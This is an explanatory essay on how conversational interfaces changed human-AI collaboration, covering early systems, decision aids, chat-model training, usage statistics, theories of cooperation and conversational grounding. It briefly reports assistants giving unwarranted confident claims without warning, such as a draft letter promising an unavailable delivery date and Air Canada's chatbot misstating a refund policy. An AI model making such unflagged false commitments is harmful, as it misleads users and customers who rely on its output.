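# How conversational interfaces changed human-AI collaboration

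## How people worked with AI before chat

A conversational interface lets people use a computer system by exchanging typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Most people have worked with artificial intelligence this way since late 2022, usually through an assistant, a language model trained to answer as a helpful partner in conversation. Researchers call people's work with AI human-AI collaboration, and they were studying it long before chat products appeared. Some tried to make machines that people could talk to, while others built decision aids, systems that recommend an answer for a person to accept or reject.

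### Talking to machines

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed a much closer partnership than the computers of the day allowed. He had recorded his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. A machine could do most of that faster, but a computer of 1960 needed a fully formulated problem and took days to return an answer. Licklider imagined a battle commander who states his problem today, sees a programmer tomorrow and receives twenty feet of printed numbers next week, after the battle is over. He wanted computers to help while people were still working out what the problem was, and to respond fast enough to keep up with the work.

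*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of sixty years of proposals like Licklider's, reads his as a plan for a co-equal partnership. Tong contrasts it with the 1962 programme of the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who treated the computer as an instrument under human control. But Licklider divided the work less equally than Tong's reading suggests. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, "at least in the early years", while the machine would test models against data and do the clerical work between decisions.

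Licklider thought language might be the most serious obstacle to working with computers. A computer had to be told every step in order, whereas a person could be given a goal and some criterion for knowing when the job was done, which people find far easier to state. He also considered speech, partly because nobody could take a general or a company president away from work to learn typing. He estimated that speech would require a vocabulary of about 2,000 words, and reported that some organisations would be glad to try to build a recogniser for it in five years.

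The first well-known program to hold a typed conversation had no goals. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a set of text-manipulation rules running on a time-shared computer at MIT. The program scans the user's sentence for keywords, picks the highest-ranked one, and tries the templates attached to it. One template matches any sentence containing "you" followed later by "me", and splits the sentence at those words. A reassembly rule then drops the opening and inserts the words between "you" and "me" into a stock phrase, so "It seems that you hate me" becomes "What makes you think I hate you". The rule would work equally well for any other verb. When the program finds no keyword, it prints an empty remark or returns to something it prepared from an earlier sentence.

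Weizenbaum deliberately gave his program the role of a psychotherapist, which did not require it to know anything. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking rather than no knowledge of boats. Users readily supplied the understanding the program lacked.

From the 1990s, engineers built dialogue systems for specific tasks, such as booking a flight. Shum, He and Li (2018) describe the usual design in *From Eliza to XiaoIce*. A speech recogniser turns sound into words. A second module identifies the domain and the user's intent, and fills in a form with fields such as departure city, destination and date. A dialogue manager checks which fields are still empty and decides whether to ask another question or query the database. Two further modules then phrase the reply and speak it. These systems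 worked very well, but only for tasks where somebody had defined the form in advance.

Apple's Siri, released in 2011, and its competitors from Google, Microsoft and Amazon brought spoken requests to a mass market and across many domains. *What Makes a Good Conversation?* (2019) still describes talk with them as constrained and task oriented. Luger and Sellen's *Like Having a Really bad PA* (2016), which reports interviews with 14 regular users, most of them on Siri, helps explain why. People began with natural sentences, such as asking whether to take an umbrella, and then cut them down until something worked. They reduced requests to keywords (one user had learned that "weather" alone was enough), slowed their speech and even changed their accents.

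Voice assistants failed at follow-up questions. When one interviewed user asked Siri about the weather today and then about tomorrow, it offered to search the web for "what about tomorrow". After two to six failures at an important task, most people stopped trying it and used the assistant only for alarms, reminders and forecasts. Hardly anyone trusted it to place a phone call, and half of those interviewed said they did not know what it could do.

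Users with a technical background also expected little and forgave errors, while others expected more and often blamed themselves when a request failed. Luger and Sellen suspect that the built-in jokes raised expectations further, since a machine capable of humour seems capable of much else. There were only fourteen volunteers, mostly male and mostly British, so we cannot tell how common any of this was. But these users learned to speak in a form that suited the machine, which is the reverse of the adjustment Licklider had hoped for.

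### Decision aids

In hospitals, courts and banks, AI mostly gave people recommendations on a screen. For example, a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, estimated whether a patient was likely to be readmitted, and a doctor decided whether to enrol the patient in a costly outpatient programme. People had no dialogue with these systems, and their role was to know when to override the recommendations.

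Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) made that knowledge measurable in *Beyond Accuracy*. They define a classifier's error boundary as a function that assigns "true" to each case the system gets right and "false" to each case it gets wrong. The user's mental model of that boundary is a guess about which cases are safe to leave to the system. When the guess is wrong, the user either accepts a wrong recommendation (overreliance) or rejects a right one (underreliance).

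To study what makes it possible to learn where an AI system fails, researchers hired 25 online workers for each condition to play a game about an assembly line. A system named Marvin labelled each passing object as defective or not, and the worker either accepted the label or pressed a button to compute the correct one. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and computing earned nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only if Marvin was right more than 80 per cent of the time on objects of that kind. The workers could not judge the objects themselves, so their earnings depended on learning where Marvin failed.

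When the errors followed a simple rule, people worked it out. One worker, whose version of Marvin failed on all small circles, first concluded that it failed only on small red ones, lost money on the blue ones, and worked out the full rule about halfway through. Scores were lower when the rule had two alternative parts instead of one, and generally lower when objects had more visible features. Scores fell most when the errors were partly random. In one condition, Marvin erred on 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule and 15 per cent of those that did not, and the share of workers choosing the better action stayed near half however long they played.

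That last result may be partly due to the payoffs. With a 15 per cent error rate, accepting a label outside the rule earns one cent on average, compared with four when errors are perfectly regular, so workers had little reason to trust Marvin even if they understood it. The broader finding, that two equally accurate systems can produce different results when a person works with them, doesn't depend on this condition. Bansal and colleagues therefore advised developers to prefer a model with simple, regular errors, sometimes even when it is slightly less accurate. However, the workers in their study learned the correct answer after every decision, which doctors and loan officers seldom do.

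These researchers hoped that a person and a machine together would do better than either alone by making up for each other's mistakes, but later meta-analyses only partly supported this. Designers needed advice before those results were available. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condensed 168 candidate recommendations from research papers, industry and the press into 18. The first two are to make clear what the system can do and how well it can do it. Others are to let users correct errors easily, hold back or offer alternatives when the system is unsure what the user wants, remember recent interactions, and explain why the system did what it did.

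Forty-nine design practitioners then looked for these guidelines in 20 popular products, from email filters to voice assistants. They found 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it broke one. The guideline on explanation was among the most often neglected, despite the volume of research on it. The exercise showed that practitioners could recognise the guidelines in real products, and it helped clarify confusing wording. It did not measure whether products that follow the guidelines lead to better work.

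### The dispute over direct manipulation

Eight of the 18 guidelines correspond to principles that Eric Horvitz published in 1999 for balancing automatic action against user control. Shneiderman and Maes debated that balance at two conferences in 1997, and their debate was printed that year as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*.

Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, argued for direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the effect within about a tenth of a second and can undo it. One of his examples plotted some 4,700 cases from a juvenile justice department by the offender's age and the days taken to reach a decision. The plot showed odd lines of dots that looked like a bug but came from drug raids, in which everyone was arrested on the same day and processed together. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent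 to anticipate such patterns, which people see at once. His deeper concern was responsibility. He argued that users who see and control what happens can answer for the result, and that presenting software as an intelligent being undermines this.

Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, argued that people had too much to keep track of and would have to delegate to software agents. She meant programs that each keep a record of one user's interests, act without waiting for instructions, keep running while the user does other things, and adapt. Her group had built a marketplace where a student could have an agent sell a used CD over two months, starting at $12, lowering the price only near the end, and never going below $9. In response to the objection that delegating means losing control, she said she willingly lets a mechanic control the details of a repair as long as the car gets fixed.

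Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the billing of their debate suggested. Maes held that an agent still needs a good visual interface beside it and that users must never feel out of control. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting adaptive algorithms inside a system as long as the behaviour users see stays predictable. Maes attributed much of the remaining disagreement to their choice of problems, since he worked with trained professionals and orderly databases and she worked with casual users of the web. That difference explains a good deal, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for a delegated act. Maes's comparison with a mechanic settles it only because a mechanic is a person one can complain to.

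Neither Shneiderman nor Maes defended conversational interfaces, and both were right about the systems then available. Shneiderman considered natural-language interaction a failure, citing commercial products that had let people query databases and spreadsheets but had already disappeared. He expected speech to stay in niches such as work that occupies the hands. Maes noted that most agents did not use natural language.

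### From text predictor to conversation partner

The technology that changed this grew out of language models, not the hand-written templates and predefined forms of older dialogue research. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters so that the token that actually came next receives a higher probability. Formally, they minimise the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. To produce text, the software picks a token using the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats.

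A model trained only this way continues documents. Given a quiz question, it may well produce another, because on many web pages one quiz question follows another. Instruction tuning makes an answer the most likely continuation of a question by continuing the same kind of training on a smaller collection of requests paired with good replies, many of them written by people hired for the purpose.

Good replies are slow to write, however, and people find it easier to compare two replies than to compose one. In preference training, raters therefore rank several replies to the same request. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each reply a score r, such that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). This probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 0 or 1 as the gap grows. Finally, they train the language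 model by reinforcement learning to produce replies with higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Strictly speaking, this procedure rewards the raters' approval. When OpenAI tested its InstructGPT models in early 2022, raters preferred the replies of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

For the chat format, developers arrange the training text as a script with labelled roles. The script often starts with a system message containing standing instructions, followed by alternating messages, called turns, from the user and the assistant. Special markers show where each turn begins and ends. The model learns to write the assistant's turns and to end each one with the closing marker, at which point the software stops and waits for the user. Without that marker, a text predictor would go on to write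 the user's next message as well.

Each time the user sends a message, the software adds it to the conversation so far and gives the whole text to the model again. This text, called the context, is the model's entire input when it writes a reply. The model itself does not change between turns. Such a system can easily interpret Allan's "what about tomorrow" because his question about today's weather is still in the context. Anything that has dropped out of the context, or never entered it, does not affect the reply. The context has a maximum length, which was a few thousand tokens in 2022 and is a million or more in some later models.

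OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. The company had fine-tuned it from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, first on conversations in which human trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages, then with preference training on ranked replies. In its announcement, OpenAI said the dialogue format made it possible for the model to answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes, challenge incorrect premises and refuse inappropriate requests. OpenAI also listed faults, including that the model usually guessed what a user meant by an ambiguous request when ideally it would have asked.

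## What conversation changed, and what counts as collaboration

A decision aid answers one question that its developers chose in advance. A chat assistant takes any request the user can put into words and usually returns a piece of work. This changes the user's share of the job in five ways.

| | Decision aid | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What the person can ask for | An answer to the question built into the system | Anything the person can describe, including help with deciding what to ask |
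| Who defines the task | The developers, in advance | The user, in each request, and often again after reading a reply |
| What the machine delivers | A recommendation, often with a score | A piece of work, such as a letter, a plan or a program |
| How people correct errors | They override the recommendation in that case, and developers may retrain the system later | They say what is wrong and get a new version, or edit the text themselves |
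| Where the person's effort goes | Operating the system, judging its recommendation and doing the rest of the work | Specifying the work and checking what comes back |

Suppose a customer asks an online shop for her money back. The £180 coffee machine she ordered as a birthday present arrived nine days late with a cracked water tank. The shop has a decision aid trained on past complaints. An employee enters the price, the delay, the type of damage and the customer's order history, and the system recommends refunding 30 per cent. The employee suspects that the customer would prefer a working machine, but she can't ask the system whether a new tank and a smaller refund would do, because the developers gave it only four possible outcomes, none of which includes a spare part. The employee can only accept or override the recommendation, and in both cases she has to write the letter to the customer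 herself.

With a chat assistant, she pastes in the complaint and the shop's refund policy and asks for a reply offering a new tank and £40. A courteous letter appears within seconds, but it promises the tank by Friday, and the shop has none until the 14th. She types that in and gets a second draft without the promise, finds it grovelling, and asks for something shorter. By the end she has typed a few dozen words of her own and read three letters. She could also have first asked the assistant what to offer, using it as a decision aid for that turn, whereas the older system could never have served as an assistant.

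Checking a letter is harder than checking a recommendation, however. Each label in Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game was either right or wrong, but a letter can have the refund right, the delivery date wrong and the tone slightly off, so the employee has to learn which parts of which letters need checking. It is also harder for the shop to know in advance how good the help will be. The shop can test the decision aid by running it on last year's complaints and counting the errors. It can test an assistant this way only if it fixes the request beforehand, which gives up much of the flexibility that made the assistant useful.

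Where people use AI heavily, checking its output can take more time than they have. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's non-technical staff would need half their working week just to read everything their AI agents produce. This is an extreme case because agents work for long stretches without the user, but the employee with three letters to read is doing the same kind of work.

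### How people divide the work

The best-known figures on what people ask assistants to do come from the companies that run them. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), working mostly inside OpenAI, had a language model label a sample of messages so that no researcher needed to read them. According to OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, the analysis drew on 1.5 million conversations, all from consumer plans.

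One set of labels sorts messages by what the user wants. "Asking" messages, which seek information or advice, made up 49 per cent of the total. "Doing" messages, which request an output or a completed task, made up 40 per cent. The remaining 11 per cent were "expressing" messages, which do neither and include personal reflection and play. In the complaint case, "What should I offer her?" would count as asking and "Draft the reply" as doing. About half of consumer use is therefore closer to consulting an adviser than to handing over work. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 per cent to more than 70 per cent in about a year, although work use also grew.

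In two-thirds of writing requests, users ask ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise modify their own words, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a United Nations University summary of the study. In those cases the user decides what to say and ChatGPT works on the wording, which is a different division of labour from the one in the shop.

In newer data from OpenAI, writing fell from 34 per cent of ChatGPT requests in July 2024 to 21 per cent, and practical advice now has the largest share, at 28.1 per cent (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Total use grew enormously over the period, so the falling share doesn't mean that people write less with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* (August 2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing"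 at work as outside it. The data miss a good deal of work because OpenAI leaves out enterprise accounts and its coding product, Codex.

These labels cannot show who made the decisions. A user may send a "doing" message after settling every detail or before settling any. The classifier also has no data on what users do with a reply outside the conversation, so it cannot distinguish a user who completely rewrites a draft from one who sends it unread.

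Researchers outside OpenAI have found another weakness in its categories. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories and applied the categories to all 202,590 conversations. The labels for asking, doing and expressing agreed only moderately with human labels. One of the researchers then read 400 conversations classed mainly as expressing and found that almost all of them also contained a request. For instance, a Nigerian user described paying a large sum to an online seller who had gone silent, and asked what to do. ChatGPT needed the story to give a useful answer, so it makes little sense to classify it separately from the question.

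Their data also suggest that people don't hand over more as they get used to an assistant, contrary to a common assumption. Among 449 long-term users, the share of "doing" conversations fell by 3 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three, while the share of "expressing" conversations rose by 13.7 points. The participants all did paid piecework online and many were students, so office workers may well behave differently. The researchers also defined expressing somewhat differently from OpenAI and labelled whole conversations by their majority category, which makes their share of expressing hard to compare with the company's 11 per cent. The change within each person is less affected by these problems.

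Anthropic's Economic Index focuses more on the division of labour. It sorts conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, into five types. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a feedback loop, the user sends the result back with corrections. Anthropic groups these two as automation and the other three as augmentation. In task iteration, the user and Claude refine something together. In validation, users get feedback on their own work. In learning, they ask for explanations.

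On this measure, the balance between augmentation and automation has shifted back and forth. According to *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), augmentation made up 56 per cent of conversations on Claude's consumer site in January 2025 and automation 41 per cent. Automation had overtaken augmentation by August, but augmentation led again in November, by 52 per cent to 45. The directive type alone rose from 27 per cent to 39, then fell to 32. Appel and colleagues suggest that new features such as persistent memory may have encouraged people to stay involved, but they still think the underlying trend is towards automation. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that augmentation had risen slightly again in a February 2026 sample.

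The February data came from one million conversations across the consumer site and the developer interface. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely to iterate and less likely to issue a directive than newer users. Anthropic had previously guessed the opposite. Experience may teach people to stay involved, or people who work this way may be more likely to keep their accounts. The company acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the two explanations.

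The latest edition, from June 2026, replaces week-long samples with continuous sampling and adds a label for what each conversation produces. Anthropic (2026) found that 17 per cent of conversations produced explanations, 15 per cent produced documents and reports, and 11 per cent produced guidance. About a sixth produced code and other technical work. In conversations about work, documents and reports were the most common output, at 20 per cent, and email drafts like the shop's made up 7 per cent. These figures cover ordinary chat and Cowork, a product for longer office tasks, but exclude Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

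Another label rates how much Claude decides for itself, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Translations score low, because the original text largely determines the answer, and websites score high. Claude Code sessions average 0.37 points more than chat and Cowork, and about two-thirds of that gap comes from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. For example, the median conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. Better models alone don't explain the gap, since it is still 0.26 points when both products run the same model, Sonnet. Some of it presumably reflects choice, because people who want to hand over a whole job will pick the product built for that.

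People can contribute more to a conversation even when the AI also produces more. In work conversations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn on tasks from the best-paid third of occupations as on tasks from the lowest-paid third, and users took 1.53 times as many turns.

Anthropic's grouping can hide how much a person contributed to the work. One of its examples of automation is a user who asks for an edited email and then wants it more casual. The shop employee, who chose the offer, caught the false promise and fixed the tone, would probably fall into the same group, while someone who asks for an explanation of refund law and then writes the letter alone counts under augmentation. Anthropic's public page describes automation as delegating to Claude and augmentation as collaborating with it, which goes further than the labels can support. "Augmentation" here also doesn't mean that anyone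 performed better. Researchers who measure performance use the word for a gain over the person working alone, and a transcript contains no such comparison.

### What collaboration requires

Philosophers had tried to say what makes an activity shared long before anyone applied the word to software. Michael Bratman gave one of the most influential answers in *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992). Suppose two employees, Ana and Ben, answer the complaint together. On Bratman's account they cooperate only if the following hold:

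- Each intends that they answer it together, which is more than each intending to do a part.
- Each intends that this happen because of the other's intention as well, and through plans that mesh, meaning that both people can carry them out. If Ana plans to refund everything and Ben plans to refuse, their plans don't mesh. Their reasons may differ.
- Neither forces the other into it.
- Each would help the other with their part in at least some circumstances where help was needed.
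- All of this is common knowledge between them: both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on.
- As they work, each responds to what the other intends and does.

The requirement about the other's intention excludes cases where one person's plan bypasses the other's intentions. If a gangster wants to go to New York with you and takes you there locked in the boot of his car, you travel together but do not cooperate, even if you had already planned to go with him.

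A chat assistant meets these conditions only if it has intentions and knows about the user's, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have either intentions or knowledge. The conditions may also be too strict for some people. Deborah Tollefsen pointed out in *Let's Pretend!* (2005) that small children play together before they have the understanding of other minds that Bratman's account seems to require. The account is also of limited use for distinguishing between machines, since if you are sceptical about machine minds, a spell-checker and a chat assistant fail its conditions in the same way.

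*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004), by Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues, addresses the practical problem of coordinating people with software and sets out four requirements for joint activity. The parties need an agreement to work together, which the paper calls the Basic Compact. This often unspoken agreement commits each party to the shared goal and to keeping the coordination going, for instance by warning the others when it can't do its part. The parties must be mutually predictable, so that each can plan around what the others will do. They must be mutually directable, so that each can redirect the others when circumstances change. And they need common ground, the knowledge that, for the purpose at hand, each has and assumes the others have.

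The requirements can conflict. Klein and colleagues observed that a system that adapts better to new situations may become harder for its human partners to predict. They also doubted that any machine foreseeable at the time could fully enter into the kind of agreement people make with each other.

A usable definition of collaboration between people and machines should include only what an observer could check, which leaves out intentions and obligations. A person and a system collaborate when both contribute to the same piece of work, each adjusts to what the other has just done, and either can change the direction of the work. Collaboration in this sense is a matter of degree. In delegation, by contrast, the person hands over the task and does nothing more until the result arrives. The work on the three drafts of the shop's letter met the first two conditions, and it would have met the third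 if the assistant had asked whether the tank was in stock.

### Tool or teammate

People still disagree, as Licklider and Engelbart did, over whether a computer is a colleague or an instrument. In September 2026, the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen reported in *UX Roundup* that users hold just two mental models of AI, tool or coworker. He adds that people who see AI as a tool delegate too little and blame themselves for weak results, while those who see it as a coworker trust it too much and don't check its work.

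The study behind the report doesn't quite show this. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) ran statistical topic models on 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, the earliest from 2018. They also interviewed AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Thirteen people took part both times, so there were 44 interviewees, mostly men and all recruited through LinkedIn. From this material, the researchers describe views of AI ranging from conventional software tool to humanlike coworker or companion.

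Nielsen treated the two ends of that range as the only two models users have. But the study did not observe ordinary users at work or test whether a person's view of AI leads to too much or too little trust. That link is Nielsen's own suggestion, though a plausible one. Anthis and colleagues cite a scheme in which AI has one of four roles (tool, servant, assistant or mediator), depending on how much autonomy it has and how involved the person is. The interviewees Nielsen quotes also disagreed. One called AI an assistant, and another dismissed talk of coworkers as a marketing ploy.

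Whatever people believe, there is an argument that a chat assistant really is a teammate. Klein and colleagues' requirements supply most of the steps:

1. Whatever meets the four requirements in a piece of joint work is a teammate in that work.
2. By responding to a request, a chat assistant takes on the user's goal and keeps working towards it.
3. The user can predict roughly what the assistant will do, and the assistant can infer from a few words what the user is after.
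4. Each can redirect the other, the user by correcting and the assistant by asking or objecting.
5. The conversation gives them common ground.
6. A chat assistant is therefore a teammate.

The fourth premise describes the largest real change from older systems, because a user can now redirect the work with an ordinary sentence. Its other half is weaker, since ChatGPT at its launch usually guessed when it should have asked. The system is also only partly predictable, because the same request can produce different letters on different days and a company can replace the model overnight. As for the fifth premise, a shared transcript records what both sides wrote but does not guarantee that they understood it the same way.

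The second premise is the hardest to defend. Under the Basic Compact, a party that cannot do its part warns the others. The assistant that promised a tank by Friday had no information about stock and gave no warning. If a colleague had done this, the employee could demand an explanation and expect him to be more careful next month. The assistant can apologise, but the apology binds nobody once the conversation is over. A defender can reply that only the behaviour matters, and that developers can train a model to give warnings reliably. On that view, the agreement is a matter of degree and the premise becomes truer as models improve, but it is still unclear who is responsible for a broken promise.

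Shneiderman has pressed this question since his debate with Maes. In his later work he asks designers to describe AI systems as powerful tools rather than intelligent teammates, or as "supertools," the word Tong uses for his position. In effect he rejects the first premise, because a team consists of people who can take responsibility, and software does not become one of them by coordinating well with them. He also thinks the word "teammate" misleads designers into imitating people and neglecting what computers do better.

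Shneiderman's alternative is based on a diagram with two axes, one for how much the computer does automatically and one for how much control the person keeps. He treats the two as independent, whereas designers had usually treated them as a trade-off. A digital camera, for example, focuses, meters the light and steadies the image automatically, while the photographer still decides what the picture will look like.

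A Canadian ruling shows that the question of responsibility has practical consequences. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a customer that bereavement discounts could be claimed after travelling. When the airline refused to pay, the customer took it to a tribunal in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that idea and ordered the airline to pay.

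Advait Sarkar's objection would apply even if every premise were true. In *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"* (2023), he argues that the phrase credits software with work done by people, including the writers whose texts went into the training data and the workers who labelled examples, often for low pay in poorer countries. He also argues that calling the system a collaborator obscures an often exploitative relationship between the companies that produce AI and the people who use it. He considers "tool" or "instrument" more accurate and fairer.

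Defenders of the team idea can answer the objection that a teammate must be an equal. Teams often have a leader and members with very different abilities, so an assistant doesn't have to match people in every respect to be a teammate. *Human-AI Teaming*, a 2021 report from the US National Academies, treats people and AI systems as a team but insists that people should be in charge of it. This answer still leaves responsibility with people, as Shneiderman does.

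Sarkar's argument about credit is less effective as a case for the word "tool". Nobody thinks of the lexicographers when a spell-checker underlines a word, so "tool" hides labour too, though it at least avoids crediting the wrong person. If the concern is the relationship between companies and users, "tool" also hides part of that, because an assistant, unlike a hammer, may follow standing instructions in a system message that the user never sees.

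"Tool" also describes the work itself poorly. The shop employee told the assistant what she wanted, it interpreted her request, and she responded to the interpretation, which is different from operating a camera. That exchange fits the definition of collaboration above reasonably well. Calling the assistant a "teammate" adds a claim about commitment and responsibility that has little support.

### Four systems compared

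Someone who writes a letter with a spell-checker is using the program rather than collaborating with it. The spell-checker contributes to the letter and is highly predictable, but it hardly adjusts to the writer. It underlines "recieve" whether she is writing an apology or a poem. She can direct it only by adding words to its dictionary, and it can direct her only by underlining. They have no common ground to speak of, since the program has no representation of what the letter is for, and nobody would say that it had agreed to anything.

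Greater competence alone would not make the spell-checker a partner. Chess engines have played better than any human for many years, but they are still closer to very good decision aids than to partners. A player analysing a game enters a position and gets back a numerical evaluation and a line of best moves. Both sides adjust to some extent, since the engine evaluates the new position when she tries another move, and its evaluation may change her plan. But the engine's goal is fixed. She may want a complicated position because her opponent is short of time, or a quiet one because a draw would win her the tournament. She can't enter such a reason into a standard engine, which keeps recommending the moves it rates highest against perfect play.

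The chat assistant can take such reasons into account, since the user only has to state them. If the shop employee mentions that this customer has complained twice before and that the shop would hate to lose her, the next draft can reflect that. The employee and the assistant both contribute to the letter and adjust. Whether the assistant can change the direction of the work depends on whether it raises problems without being asked. An assistant that only complies doesn't meet that part of the definition, however well it writes. The assistant also has only its context to work from, so when the employee opens a new conversation for the next complaint, she has to explain again that the shop never promises delivery dates.

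An assistant with lasting memory removes some of that repetition. Usually, the software saves notes from earlier conversations and adds relevant ones to the context of a new one, without changing the model itself. The rule about delivery dates and the employee's preference for short letters can then carry over to the next complaint. This improves common ground and makes the assistant's inferences about her more accurate. But it can also make the assistant less predictable to her, because a reply may now depend on a note she has forgotten or never saw. If the shop changes its refund policy in March but the old policy is still in the notes, the assistant may keep applying the old one in April.

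Memory also brings the assistant somewhat closer to the Basic Compact. An employee can say "from now on, ask me about stock before you mention a date", and if the note survives and the model follows it, the assistant will behave next month as though it had made a promise. Klein and colleagues also require a partner who can no longer keep a promise to say so. If the note is deleted, the employee gets no such warning and may find out only when another letter promises a tank by Friday.

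## Common ground between user and assistant

People establish common ground through a process called grounding, in which they acknowledge, check, ask and correct until each can assume that the other has understood. Researchers have measured how much grounding language models do, and a medical trial published in 2026 shows what can happen when a conversation has too little of it.

### How people do it

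Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe a recorded conversation in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara replies "have a car?" and Alan says "yeah" before she answers no. On their account, Alan only presented his question when he first spoke, and he succeeded in asking it once Barbara showed that she had understood.

Every contribution has a presentation phase and an acceptance phase. By the end of the presentation, the listener may have missed the utterance, noticed it without hearing it properly, heard it without understanding it, or understood it. Barbara had understood the start of Alan's question but not the end, so she repeated the end, which showed him what to clear up. When someone has misspoken or misunderstood, one of the two repairs the mistake, for example by saying "I meant Tuesday". Speakers prefer to repair their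 own utterances, since waiting for the other person to object takes extra turns.

People look for positive evidence that they have been understood, such as an acknowledgement like "uh huh", continued attention, or a next turn that fits, and don't take silence as proof. A next turn that doesn't fit exposes the misunderstanding, as when Groucho Marx says he wants Chico to meet Mr. Jones and Chico asks where he should meet him. If every acknowledgement needed another acknowledgement, no conversation would end. A fitting next turn avoids this because it accepts the last contribution and starts a new one at the same time.

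How much evidence of understanding people want depends on what they are doing. Clark and Brennan's grounding criterion is that both parties believe the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. A nod is enough for gossip, but in British calls to directory enquiries, where one wrong digit makes a phone number useless, customers repeated the number back more than 70 per cent of the time.

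Speakers try to minimise the work that both people do together, a tendency Clark and Brennan call the principle of least collaborative effort. Offering a rough phrase and letting the listener help often takes less effort than preparing a perfect sentence. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, observed this in pairs of people who had to identify abstract figures. One speaker tried "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a questioning tone that invited the partner to say whether the description was good enough. In such exchanges, the two people repair, expand or replace the phrase until both accept it.

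The effort needed to establish common ground depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eight features that a medium may have, including shared surroundings, sight, sound and the ability to reread or revise a message, and eleven "costs" that vary with them. Face to face, a well-timed "okay" takes almost no effort, while a long pause suggests a problem. In a letter nobody notices the pause, but changing speakers takes so much effort that people say more in each turn.

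In text chat with an assistant, the user can revise a message before sending it and reread the whole exchange, as with email, but replies arrive within seconds. Neither side can nod to show understanding. The largest difference from conversation between people is that an assistant can produce five hundred words without effort, while the user still has to make the effort to read them. Clark and Brennan had no reason to consider this, because they wrote about two people.

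### What assistants leave out

Suppose Ana, who works at the shop, asks her colleague Ben to write to "the coffee machine woman". "The one with the cracked tank?" he asks. Ana says yes and tells him to offer a new tank and forty pounds. Ben repeats "forty" as he writes it down, then asks when the tank will arrive. Ana says there are none until the 14th.

In 15 seconds Ben has checked whom Ana means, confirmed the amount and obtained a fact she had left out. The assistant received much the same request and wrote a finished letter without asking anything first. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the letter was a fitting next turn, and it gave far more detailed evidence of how the assistant had interpreted the request than an "okay" would have. But the false delivery date was in a courteous paragraph, and the employee had to find it.

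If a draft takes seconds to produce and a glance to reject, guessing and correcting can take the user and assistant less effort than going through three clarifying questions first. Guessing works badly when the user can't recognise the error, or when the error does harm before anyone notices.

Long before chat interfaces, users had to work out for themselves whether a computer had done what they intended. Brennan (1998), in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, gives the example of a man who copies two reports into a directory called "public", forgetting that he never created it. The system writes the first report to a file of that name, overwrites it with the second, and shows only a new prompt. Brennan argued that graphical interfaces succeeded because they immediately showed people the effect of each action, and that it mattered little whether designers thought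 of the computer as a tool or an agent. She and a colleague proposed that a spoken system should adjust its feedback to how much harm a misunderstanding could do. For example, it should ask for confirmation before deleting something if it may have misheard "read" as "delete".

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) examined how far language models work to establish common ground. They took 100 conversations between people from each of three collections, which covered emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. At each point where the supporter, teacher or persuader had spoken, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. A second model then labelled the human and generated messages for three acts: asking what someone meant, asking a follow-up question, and acknowledging what they had said.

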